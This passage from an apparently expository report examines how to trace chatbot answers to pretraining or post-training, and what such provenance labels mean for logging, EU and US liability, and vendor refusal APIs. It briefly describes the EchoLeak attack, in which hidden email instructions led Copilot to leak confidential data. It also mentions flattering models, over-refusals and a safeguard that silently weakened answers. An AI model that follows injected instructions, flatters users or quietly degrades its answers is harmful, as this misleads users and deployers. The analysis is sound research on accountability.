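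Labels might help developers more when counted across many answers. In a hypothetical case, if the share of a service's unusual answers attributed to the system prompt jumped from 2% to 40% overnight, an engineer would know where to look first. Such counts need large numbers of answers, because a pattern like the goblins' is invisible in any single one, and they would also need to be broken down by version and setting. OpenAI got the 66.7% figure that led it to Nerdy by recording which personality each user had chosen, not by analysing the network.

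### What to keep with each answer

If investigators mostly need records, a service could store enough with each answer to work out its provenance later.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a framework for investigating the causes of harmful incidents involving AI agents, which act through tools such as web browsers. Most of it applies to chatbots too. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data, learning methods and the system prompt; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and "cognitive errors", such as overlooking an instruction. These categories are not based on the boundary between pretraining and post-training. When a cause could fit two categories, they recommend choosing the one that is more useful for finding a remedy, which would be a good rule for provenance labels too.

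They recommend that developers and deployers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, not only the model's, together with the exact versions in use. Applied to the cases above, their advice suggests the following record for each answer:

| What to store | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and memories | Grok's behaviour in July depended on both its instructions and the posts it was answering |
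| The version of the model and of the surrounding software | ChatGPT's flattery arrived with a new model, and Grok's offensive posts with a software update |
| Settings such as the chosen personality | Two thirds of the goblins came from a single setting |
| The model's reasoning, its answer and any tool results | Claude's 491 is puzzling only to someone who can see that the tool returned 492 |
| The decisions of every filter, and any switch to another model | A filter can block an answer that the model would have given |
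| The random seed and other sampling settings | An investigator may need to reproduce the answer |

Investigators can't rely on a published prompt to show which instructions a model was given. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July incident was missing from the company's published prompt history, so anyone who relied on that history would have tested the wrong instructions.

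The service could store each version of its long system prompt once, rather than millions of times, and attach a hash to each answer. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character of the prompt. Ezell and colleagues consider the model's written reasoning valuable too, but warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Other records are kept for the model as a whole rather than for each answer. Ezell and colleagues ask for a change log for each version, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods. Investigating the goblin case required more detail, because OpenAI needed the answers from RL and the score each reward gave them. To apply the but-for test, a developer would also have to keep the base model and a copy from after each stage of post-training. A record of which earlier model wrote the SFT examples would help trace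 an answer like GPT-5.5's goblins.

Conversations contain private information, which limits how long a service should keep them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. The first goblin count was in November, and the link to Nerdy emerged only months later, after GPT-5.4, so November conversations kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then. Word counts by version and personality would still have been available, and they reveal little about any user. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for longer when an agent handles something risky, such as a financial decision, or when an incident needs further investigation.

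### Who can examine the records

Outside investigators usually lack this material. In 2025, for example, researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had failed to stop this, but not whether the model had misidentified the instructions as the user's or had identified them as suspect and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the logs, the model's reasoning and the history of the defences.

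Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on a company's premises or through special interfaces that expose the model's internals, using the same model version and software environment as in the incident. They think a severe enough incident could justify this access, though it may not always be warranted. As an example of cooperation with outsiders, they cite the pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. Those tests came before any incident, so they are weak evidence of how much access a company would give after one.

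How well an evaluator can trace a behaviour to its source depends largely on what they can examine. An evaluator who can only prompt the finished model could confirm that it mentions goblins but could not find the reward that caused this. One who also had the base model could check a but-for label. Tracing the cause within post-training would also require the training data and the reward scores, which companies have strong commercial reasons to protect.

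Users and deployers can't expect that kind of access, but they can keep their own records. OpenAI lets people include a conversation's identifier when they report a problem, so its staff can find the logs. The maker of the news app could store each refused article with the instructions it sent, the mode it used, the model version and the wording of the refusal. It could then see whether refusals had increased after an update from Apple or after a change to its own instructions.

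## Provenance as evidence of fault and liability

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI investigated their chatbots to repair them. A court deciding who should pay for harm caused by an answer may not need to know which stage of training produced the answer, depending on the legal claim. Some rules apply even if nobody was at fault, some depend on whose words the answer contains, and a few depend on what the developer intended. No court appears to have ruled on a provenance label yet.

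### Liability without fault in the European Union

Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine and a user who follows the advice falls ill. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It requires the user to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

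Courts judge this from all the circumstances, including the product's labelling, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. The Directive's list doesn't mention how a fault got into the product, and it is hard to see why that would matter. The dose is equally dangerous whether the model learned it from a web page or from a dialogue a contractor wrote.

According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, software is a product even when it runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. But information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book. A developer might argue that a wrong dose is information, like a misprint in a medical handbook. A "pretraining" label would make this argument sound stronger, because the dose would seem to come from someone else's text. The obvious reply is that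 the software composed this answer for this user, and that composing answers is the product's purpose. The recitals don't settle which description fits a chatbot.

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but purely financial loss doesn't count. The maker of the news app therefore couldn't recover money lost through refusals, whether pretraining or post-training caused the refusals.

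The injured user must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This can be very difficult with complex technology, so the Directive makes it easier:

1. If the user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
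2. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. If the user has established a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes them.

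The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but the user never has to show where in training the fault arose. The user must prove that the defect caused the illness, while a provenance label concerns an earlier causal link, from the training to the answer.

The developer's defences don't make the training stage much more important. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But the developer could have found this fault by asking the finished model about doses, even if it came from pretraining on trillions of tokens that no one could read. A developer can also argue that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the developer's control, which would include a later round of post-training.

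### When two companies share the training

The stage matters more when one company did the pretraining and another did the post-training. Suppose one company pretrains a model and licenses it to a second, which fine-tunes it and sells it as a health chatbot under its own name. The second company is the chatbot's manufacturer. The first is a component manufacturer and is also liable if its model made the chatbot defective, unless it proves that the defect is attributable to the chatbot's design or to the second company's instructions.

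A company that substantially modifies someone else's product without the original manufacturer's involvement, and puts it back on the market, also counts as a manufacturer. It avoids liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. "Part" is hard to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning can change nearly every parameter a little. The company could instead show that the original model gives the same dangerous dose when asked the same question. This but-for comparison may be more useful here than anywhere else in European law.

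If both companies are liable, the injured user can claim the full amount from either without waiting for them to agree. The one that pays can then try to recover a share from the other, and a reliable label could help them divide the compensation. But if the first company had given its model away outside any commercial activity, it wouldn't be liable under the Directive, and the second could be liable for a defect it did nothing to create.

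The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before they harm anyone. Systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. People affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 for uses like these. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, with more time for models already on the market.

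None of these duties requires anyone to name a training stage. A rejected job applicant wants to know what counted against the application, and "post-training" wouldn't explain that. But breaking one of the AI Act's rules could make a product liability case easier for the claimant to win, if a court regards that rule as a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

### Design and care in the American chatbot cases

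People who sue chatbot companies in the United States usually claim that the product's design was defective and that the company was negligent, meaning that it didn't take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of both claims. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character.

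In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

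Conway's distinction doesn't match the one between pretraining and post-training. A missing age check, for example, comes from neither stage. A chatbot's habit of insisting that it is a real person might come from pretraining, since real people wrote most of the text, but the developer chooses whether to train it out. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls Conway's distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

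Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, partly because Google had invented and first built the underlying model. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what others build with it. A supplier facing such a claim would want evidence that its model behaved acceptably before another company fine-tuned it.

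In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns the death of a 16-year-old, the family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In February 2026 a California court grouped the case with others in a single proceeding, which covers twelve cases according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case is still going on, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the merits.

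Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel. The states cite flattery by some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged. A "post-training" label on a flattering answer would help the states, though OpenAI has already publicly linked the flattery of April 2025 to its own training.

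A "pretraining" label would be a weak defence to a claim of defective design. An ordinary customer's expectations concern the finished product. California also lets claimants argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, which usually means comparing it with a safer design that the company could have used. A but-for label is based on a comparison with the base model, which nobody intended to offer as a chatbot. If the base model would also have encouraged a suicidal user, the answer would be labelled "pretraining", but the developer would still have released a chatbot without training that behaviour out of it.

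In a negligence case, what the company knew matters more than which training stage produced the answer. Conway accepted that Google might have known the product was defective, because its employees had allegedly warned that users could read too much meaning into a model's text. OpenAI, by contrast, says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Provenance evidence could indirectly help show what a developer knew. For example, a developer that had written training dialogues about suicidal users could hardly say it hadn't thought of them.

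### Whether pretraining text belongs to someone else

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information "provided by another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). In the federal Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what allegedly makes the content illegal.

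The training stage might matter more here than anywhere else in American law. Nearly everything in a pretraining corpus is other people's writing, so a developer could argue that a chatbot repeating a false accusation from a web forum is passing on information from the forum. That would be harder to argue for an answer learned from dialogues the developer paid people to write.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, work through this argument for several ways of building a chatbot. They place models on a spectrum from a search engine, which is likely to have immunity, to a "creative engine", which is not:

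| What the system produces | Chance of immunity, according to Henderson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| New text from a base model | Low in many cases, but higher if the text stays close to the training data |
| Exact quotations from existing pages | High, unless the selection changes the meaning |
| New text based on retrieved pages | Uncertain, and doubtful for anything the model invents |
| Answers shaped by text the company commissioned | Lower, because the company looks more like a publisher |
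| Answers shaped by ratings that users gave without the company's direction | Possibly higher |

Courts have given search engines immunity for the automatic snippets under their results, so AI systems that quote their sources have a good case for immunity too. But when someone asked one system what to do during a seizure, it quoted a medical website's list of what *not* to do. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to be less willing to grant immunity in such a case, because the system made the advice dangerous even though every word came from the website.

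They also point out a perverse incentive. Carefully written training dialogues can make a model safer, but the more a company relies on them, the more it looks like the author of the model's output. If the company relies on the public's text and ratings instead, it preserves more of its argument for immunity but leaves the model open to manipulation.

One reply to the argument that pretraining text belongs to someone else is that models rarely copy long passages of it. Another, from an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, is that a defence based on "remixing" training data should fail if the falsehood didn't exist anywhere before the chatbot wrote it. A model can combine a real person's name with a real crime and produce an accusation that no one ever made. A provenance label might correctly attribute the name and the crime to pretraining even though the accusation is new.

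In *Bouck v. Meta*, a court applied the material contribution test to generated text. The plaintiffs lost money in a stock fraud advertised on Facebook and alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the ads' false statements. In March 2026 the judge declined to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the tool wouldn't have produced the language "without the inspiration from the scammers", but that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent ads. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 protects text a model copies from its index or its user, but not new text it creates.

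If a scammer's prompt didn't make the text someone else's, the people whose writing is in a pretraining corpus seem an even less likely source, since they supplied nothing for that particular answer. But *Bouck* didn't concern training data, and the judge was only deciding whether the allegations, if true, were enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues for extending Section 230 to generative AI, comparing it to content-neutral algorithms that only transmit what users post. Courts seem to be moving the other way, and Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes them as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection early in generative AI cases.

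A label with two values would also be too crude for this argument. "Post-training" covers both a contractor's dialogue and a user's thumbs-up, which Henderson and colleagues treat differently. "Pretraining" would cover refusal dialogues that a developer had generated for the corpus, even though these are the company's own material. Naming the training stage would not be enough to support immunity, because the developer would need to match the unlawful statement to a document that contained it and show that the model had added nothing that made it unlawful.

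### Whether trained behaviour is the developer's speech

A developer can also argue that the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech, protects its chatbot's answers. Post-training seems to support this argument better than pretraining does, because it brings answers into line with a company's "editorial priorities or values", as Henderson and colleagues observe. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print, and a company might claim the same protection for a chatbot it has trained not to endorse political candidates. A "trained refusal" label would then help the developer by showing that the refusal was its own choice.

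The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) makes a broader argument for protecting AI output, which doesn't depend on whether the output comes from pretraining or post-training. It warns that without protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people, and litigants could force developers to remove views the litigants dislike.

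Garcia replied that the First Amendment protects speech but not a chatbot's predictive text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* similarly says that developers give a chatbot rough parameters and then "it's on its own", unlike a program written to say something specific.

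Conway was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage". Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because strings of words are speech and the question is who is speaking. Conway did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. If that right is enough, provenance hardly matters, because readers have the same interest in receiving an answer whichever stage produced it.

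The criticism about rough parameters is more convincing for some behaviour than for others. OpenAI's goblins came from post-training but did not reflect any opinion held at OpenAI. The speech argument therefore needs evidence of intent as well as of the training stage.

Claiming an editor's rights also conflicts with claiming Section 230 immunity, because a company has to say that the answer is its own for the first and that it contains somebody else's information for the second. Goldman notes that relying on listeners' rights allowed the *Garcia* defendants to avoid saying whether they were publishers. A provenance label on every answer would make it harder for companies to avoid that question.

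The *Bouck* plaintiffs faced a similar conflict. They got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta had helped create the false statements. In June 2026 the judge dismissed their case because of that same allegation. He reasoned that if Meta's own statements had led people to buy shares, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred their state-law claims.

### Rules that depend on intent

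A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to models that US agencies buy. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In a memo on unbiased AI, Vought tells agencies how to apply the order.

If an agency's summarising tool refused to summarise an article about the Federal Reserve, as the news app did, a "pretraining" or "post-training" label would not show whether the vendor had broken this rule, because the training stage does not establish the vendor's intent. A label could still help a vendor comply if it disclosed a judgement the vendor had deliberately trained into the model, because users could then readily see that judgement.

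Intent can also decide whether speech loses its protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, families sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. The court held that the First Amendment wouldn't protect the publisher if it had meant to help criminals, and the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it had. Henderson and colleagues consider such intent nearly impossible to prove against the developer of a large model. Evidence from post-training would often suggest that the developer had no such intent, because most developers train their models to refuse requests for help with crimes.

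The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If an AI agent broke into another company's computers while doing an ordinary task, the developer's statement that "we never trained it to do that" would help the claimant by showing that the action was unintended. The same statement would be a defence under the order on ideological judgements. A label that reported intent separately from the training stage would be relevant to both rules, but a developer might describe the same behaviour differently depending on which rule it faced.

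### When the probability is close to even

Claimants in American civil cases generally have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. If a health chatbot refuses to discuss a suspected overdose and the delay in treatment injures someone, the company that pretrained the model and the company that fine-tuned it might dispute whether fine-tuning was necessary for the refusal. If the only evidence is that base models refuse 48% of the time on average and finished models refuse 90% of the time, the probability that fine-tuning was necessary is between 47% and 58%.

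Whichever company has the burden of proof then loses. The pretraining company would have to show that fine-tuning was necessary, the probability of which could be as low as 47%, while the fine-tuning company would have to show that it was unnecessary, which could be as low as 42%. A legal presumption that shifts the burden of proof could therefore matter more than the measurements.

Most of the lawsuits concern the opposite failure, in which a chatbot gives an answer that it should have refused. The same averages can't show whether post-training was necessary for such an answer. Out of 100 harmful requests, the finished models answered 10 and the base models 52. The 10 could all be requests that the base models would also have answered, in which case post-training was necessary for none of the harmful answers, or they could all be among the 48 that the base models refused, in which case it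 was necessary for every one. The probability that post-training was necessary for a given harmful answer could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The overall fall in harmful answers is evidence that the developer took care, but it doesn't show that post-training was harmless in a particular case. In Goodfire's study of OLMo 2, preference training undid a safeguard that SFT had added.

Running both models many times on the actual conversation could narrow the range, as it can for refusals. The parties would need the stored conversation and both models, which gives a court another reason to order disclosure.

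### What a developer would want the label to read

American courts generally allow a claimant to use a company's own statements against it. If "post-training mainly accounts for this" appeared under a dangerous answer, it would amount to an admission that the company's own work had shaped the answer. A developer that labelled millions of answers a day would be producing such statements before it knew which answers would lead to lawsuits. The most convenient label depends on the rule:

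| Claim or rule | More convenient label for the developer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability, with one company responsible for all the training | Neither | A defect counts wherever it arose |
| Negligence | Pretraining | It suggests that nobody at the company had worked on the behaviour |
| Section 230 | Pretraining | The words look more like someone else's |
| Free speech | Post-training | The words look more like the company's own |
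| Order on ideological judgements | Pretraining | It suggests that nobody intended the judgement |

A developer would probably prefer to blame pretraining. It could do so without lying, by choosing a prompt that makes the base model refuse more often or by moving refusal dialogues into the pretraining corpus. But a misleading label would also carry risk. In their suits, the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and a false statement about where an answer came from could lead to a similar charge.

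The safest choice for a developer may be not to compute labels at all. The EU's disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant already has, so a label that nobody computed can't be disclosed. An expert could still use the models and logs to make the comparison, but only after somebody had sued. American evidence law deals with a similar problem by generally barring claimants from using repairs made after an accident as proof of fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Lawmakers could protect provenance labels in the same way, but injured people would lose useful evidence.

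Labels could also shift blame to deployers. If the developer's label on the news app's refusal read "the app's own instructions led to this", the app's maker would have no way to check it. The developer would be writing evidence for a dispute to which it was a party. In Europe, neither company could use a contract to limit what it owed an injured user, but they would still argue over their shares of the liability, and the deployer would have much less information than the developer.

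### Who would verify a label

Once a lawsuit has begun, a court can check a label by ordering the developer to give an expert confidential access. Catching errors earlier would require routine testing of labels. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US Congress, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, competition could tempt the verifiers to be lenient.

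These accounts of the bill don't mention provenance labels, but an auditor could test but-for labels fairly easily. It could draw 400 labelled answers at random, rerun the base and finished models on the stored conversations, and count the wrong labels, which would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. The auditor would have to choose the answers itself and look separately at those that had led to complaints, because a low overall error rate could hide many mistakes among the few answers likely to end up in court. It would also need the developer's training records to confirm that the model the company called "base" dated from before any safety training.

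## What products already tell users and deployers

For now, users and deployers have only the signals that come with an answer. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all gave deployers machine-readable fields that help explain why a request was blocked or refused, and chat apps gave users short notices. Many of these signals show that a filter intervened, and a few show that the model itself declined. None of the fields described in the companies' guides identifies a stage of training.

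### One refusal, seen by a deployer and by a user

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* includes a sample reply to a request that a safety classifier has blocked. The deployer's software receives these fields, among others:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | claude-fable-5 |
| Content | Empty |
| Stop reason | refusal |
| Category | cyber |
| Explanation | "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." |
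| Tokens | 412 read, none written |

According to Anthropic's help pages, a user whose message Fable blocks in Anthropic's own apps can edit it and try again, or send it to a less capable model. In another company's app, what the user sees depends on how the app handles the code. It might show the explanation, or nothing, because the content is empty and the reply counts as a success. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a deployer who monitors only error rates won't notice these refusals.

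A deployer can also have a second model answer automatically when the first declines. The reply then includes the name of the model that answered, and a marker records which model declined, which one took over and the category that triggered the switch. For about an hour, the service may send later messages in that conversation straight to the second model. Those replies have no marker because no model declined. An app that relied on the marker would tell the user about the first switch but not that the second model wrote the later replies, although the usage record still shows which model answered.

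OpenAI's notices give users less information. One reads "This content can't be shown". Some older versions use "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which at least points to the user's history. OpenAI says the message can depend on both the request and recent activity on the account, so someone who gets the shorter notice can't tell which mattered. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. It suggests retrying an allowed request with a narrower scope, but says new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed, so the advice only partly helps a user decide whether to reword the question or give up.

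Some products notify users when they switch models. OpenAI's coding tool Codex shows a notice when it reroutes a suspicious cybersecurity request to GPT-5.2, according to Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations angered many paying users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some Claude models decide for themselves to end a conversation after persistent abuse. The user can't continue that chat but can start another.

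### What a filter's code establishes

The four companies' interfaces for deployers differ in what they report:

| | A filter intervened | The model declined | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Finish reason "content_filter" | A "refusal" field, with structured outputs | 13 categories, each from 0 to 1, on request |
| Anthropic | Stop reason "refusal", often with a category | Ordinary text | None documented |
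| Google | Codes such as "SAFETY" and "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" | No separate code | Probability and severity in four categories |
| Microsoft Azure | An error, or finish reason "content_filter" | No separate code among the filter signals | Severity in four categories, from "safe" to "high" |

A filter's code is exact because the filter is a separate program and the service records what it did. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. In its sample of a blocked answer, "dangerous content" has a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43, while the other three categories all have probability scores below 0.23. A deployer can see which category caused the block without inferring anything about the network.

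Azure can also identify the deployer's own settings as the cause. In one example from Microsoft, the error message includes the name of a custom list of banned terms, "ChineseBlockList", and shows that the hate and self-harm filters found nothing. This is the closest signal to a label reading "the app's own instructions led to this", though it covers only a blocklist, not a system prompt. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* also describes a code that marks answers sent unchecked because the filter failed to run. Without it, a deployer could mistake an unchecked answer for an approved one.

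OpenAI gives a similarly exact signal when it blocks a request because of a user's history. A deployer can attach a stable identifier to each of its users. According to OpenAI's guide to safety checks, if OpenAI blocks an identifier after a clear violation, later GPT-5 requests from that user return an "identifier blocked" error, so rewording the question would not help.

Deployers can also infer intent from category codes, because each code stands for a policy. Anthropic's named categories cover cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. The restriction on competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms, so a deployer who sees that code can tell that the company was protecting its business, which they couldn't learn from the label "post-training".

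These codes show exactly what the filter did, but the filter may have been wrong. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger its classifiers. Some codes, such as Google's "OTHER", are also vague. And most filters are themselves trained models, but the code doesn't show where a filter learned to flag a particular article.

Scores are easier to misread. OpenAI's moderation scores can accompany an answer without blocking it, and OpenAI notes that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. A high score on a refusal therefore doesn't mean the score caused the refusal. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, so the same text may score differently later. Google doesn't update its configurable filters for a model it has already released, which makes old and new scores easier to compare.

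The exact codes may cover a shrinking share of refusals. Google's *Safety settings* says the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because of the model's "inherent safety". If developers rely more on the model itself to refuse requests, deployers will more often have to explain refusals that no filter caused.

### What a refusal field leaves out

With OpenAI's structured outputs, a deployer specifies the exact format of the answer, such as a name and a date, so that software can read it. A refusal wouldn't fit that format, so OpenAI puts it in a separate refusal field.

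A model can refuse a request even when the API's refusal field is empty. In a 2024 example from the forum thread *The refusal in the API is always null*, GPT-4o mini answered a question about building a bomb with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The request hadn't asked for a structured output. The API returned the refusal as ordinary text, with a null refusal field and the finish reason "stop", as for any completed answer.

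The guides are also inconsistent about whether the model or a safety system declined. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs attributes the refusal to the model in its main text, but to the "OpenAI safety system" in its sample code comments. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* summarises its refusal code as Claude declining to respond, then explains that safety classifiers return it. According to Anthropic's current table of refusal types, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in June, in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that these refusals carry the same code as a classifier's block. If that is still true, a refusal code without a category could mean that either the model or a classifier declined.

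The finish reason and filter results, though imperfect, would have helped diagnose Azure's refusals of requests about medical appointments, but nobody who answered Mujtaba asked for them. An error or a "content_filter" code would have pointed to the filter. A normal finish with nothing filtered would have pointed to the model or to a layer the codes don't cover. Neither result would have explained why changing region helped.

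OpenAI's *Chat* reference also describes a field relevant to provenance, which gives log-probabilities for the tokens of a refusal and the most likely alternatives at each position. Where these are available, a deployer could see how close the decision to refuse was. A log-probability of −0.05 for the opening token means a probability of about 95%, while −0.7 means about 50%. In the second case, a small change to the instructions might be enough to get an answer. But these figures come from the finished model, and a but-for label would also need the base model's.

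The maker of the news app could already tell filter errors from the model's own refusals, but these interfaces offer little information beyond that. The maker couldn't tell whether Apple had trained the model to decline.

### What developers say a refusal should explain

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, including when they decline a request. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should be open about any way in which it isn't fully helping, and shouldn't pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. It may withhold the reason if giving it would break a policy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also says that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere, and that it shouldn't give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise.

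Both documents require the model to disclose that it is declining but leave the reason optional, so a provenance label would go well beyond them. They are rules for the model, and other parts of the system can still do what the rules are meant to prevent. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard meant to weaken some answers without telling the user, although a model that chose to do the same would have violated the constitution. Detailed signals may also help people who want to defeat safeguards or copy a model. Anthropic already charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

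### "Cannot" and "should not"

A refusal could at least indicate whether the model is unable or unwilling to help. The distinction comes from *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which notes that earlier lists of refusals dealt almost entirely with requests a model shouldn't fulfil. "Cannot" refusals have other causes, such as missing information or a kind of input the model can't process. For example, a user can supply a transcript if a chatbot can't open a recording, but that won't help if the chatbot refuses because of the content.

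Von Recum and colleagues divided refusals into 16 categories and collected examples from public post-training datasets by starting with a few refusals and searching for others with similar meaning. One person labelled more than 8,600 examples, and four people independently labelled another 500. The researchers also generated over 100,000 artificial refusals and trained classifiers to sort them, so that an outsider could audit a chatbot from its answers alone.

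People don't always agree on what counts as a refusal, so the method counts an answer as one if a large enough share of the labellers say it is. With four labellers, two votes are enough at a threshold of one half but not at three quarters. A refusal can also belong to several categories. For example, a chatbot might decline to diagnose a rash both because it can't see the rash and because it shouldn't replace a doctor.

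A classifier of this kind relies on the wording of a refusal, which can be false. Pythia often said it was unable to help with harmful requests, so the classifier would have labeled those refusals "cannot", although the harmful content presumably prompted many of them. The evidence that stated reasons can reflect a real difference inside the network is somewhat reassuring.

The distinction between "cannot" and "should not" doesn't show which stage of training a refusal came from. Von Recum and colleagues describe refusals as something models learn in post-training, but base models refuse too. A "cannot" can also have several sources. For example, a chatbot may say it can't browse the web both because the deployer didn't provide a browser and because it learned the sentence from SFT dialogues. Knowing whether a refusal means "cannot" or "should not" would often help a user more than knowing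 the training stage, because it suggests what to try next.

### Services that link answers to training text

A few services go further and show text connected to an answer. In Ai2's public playground, OLMoTrace displays training documents that share wording with the model's output, but this overlap doesn't establish that those documents caused the answer.

The AI company Seekr makes a stronger claim for models its customers fine-tune. Seekr's *Attribute a response to training data* describes an interface that takes a question, and optionally an answer the model has already given, and returns question-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data. Each pair is labeled with its source file and an influence level of high, medium or low, where "high" means the pair "strongly shaped the response". The guide doesn't explain how Seekr calculates the levels or say whether it has tested them by removing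 pairs and retraining.

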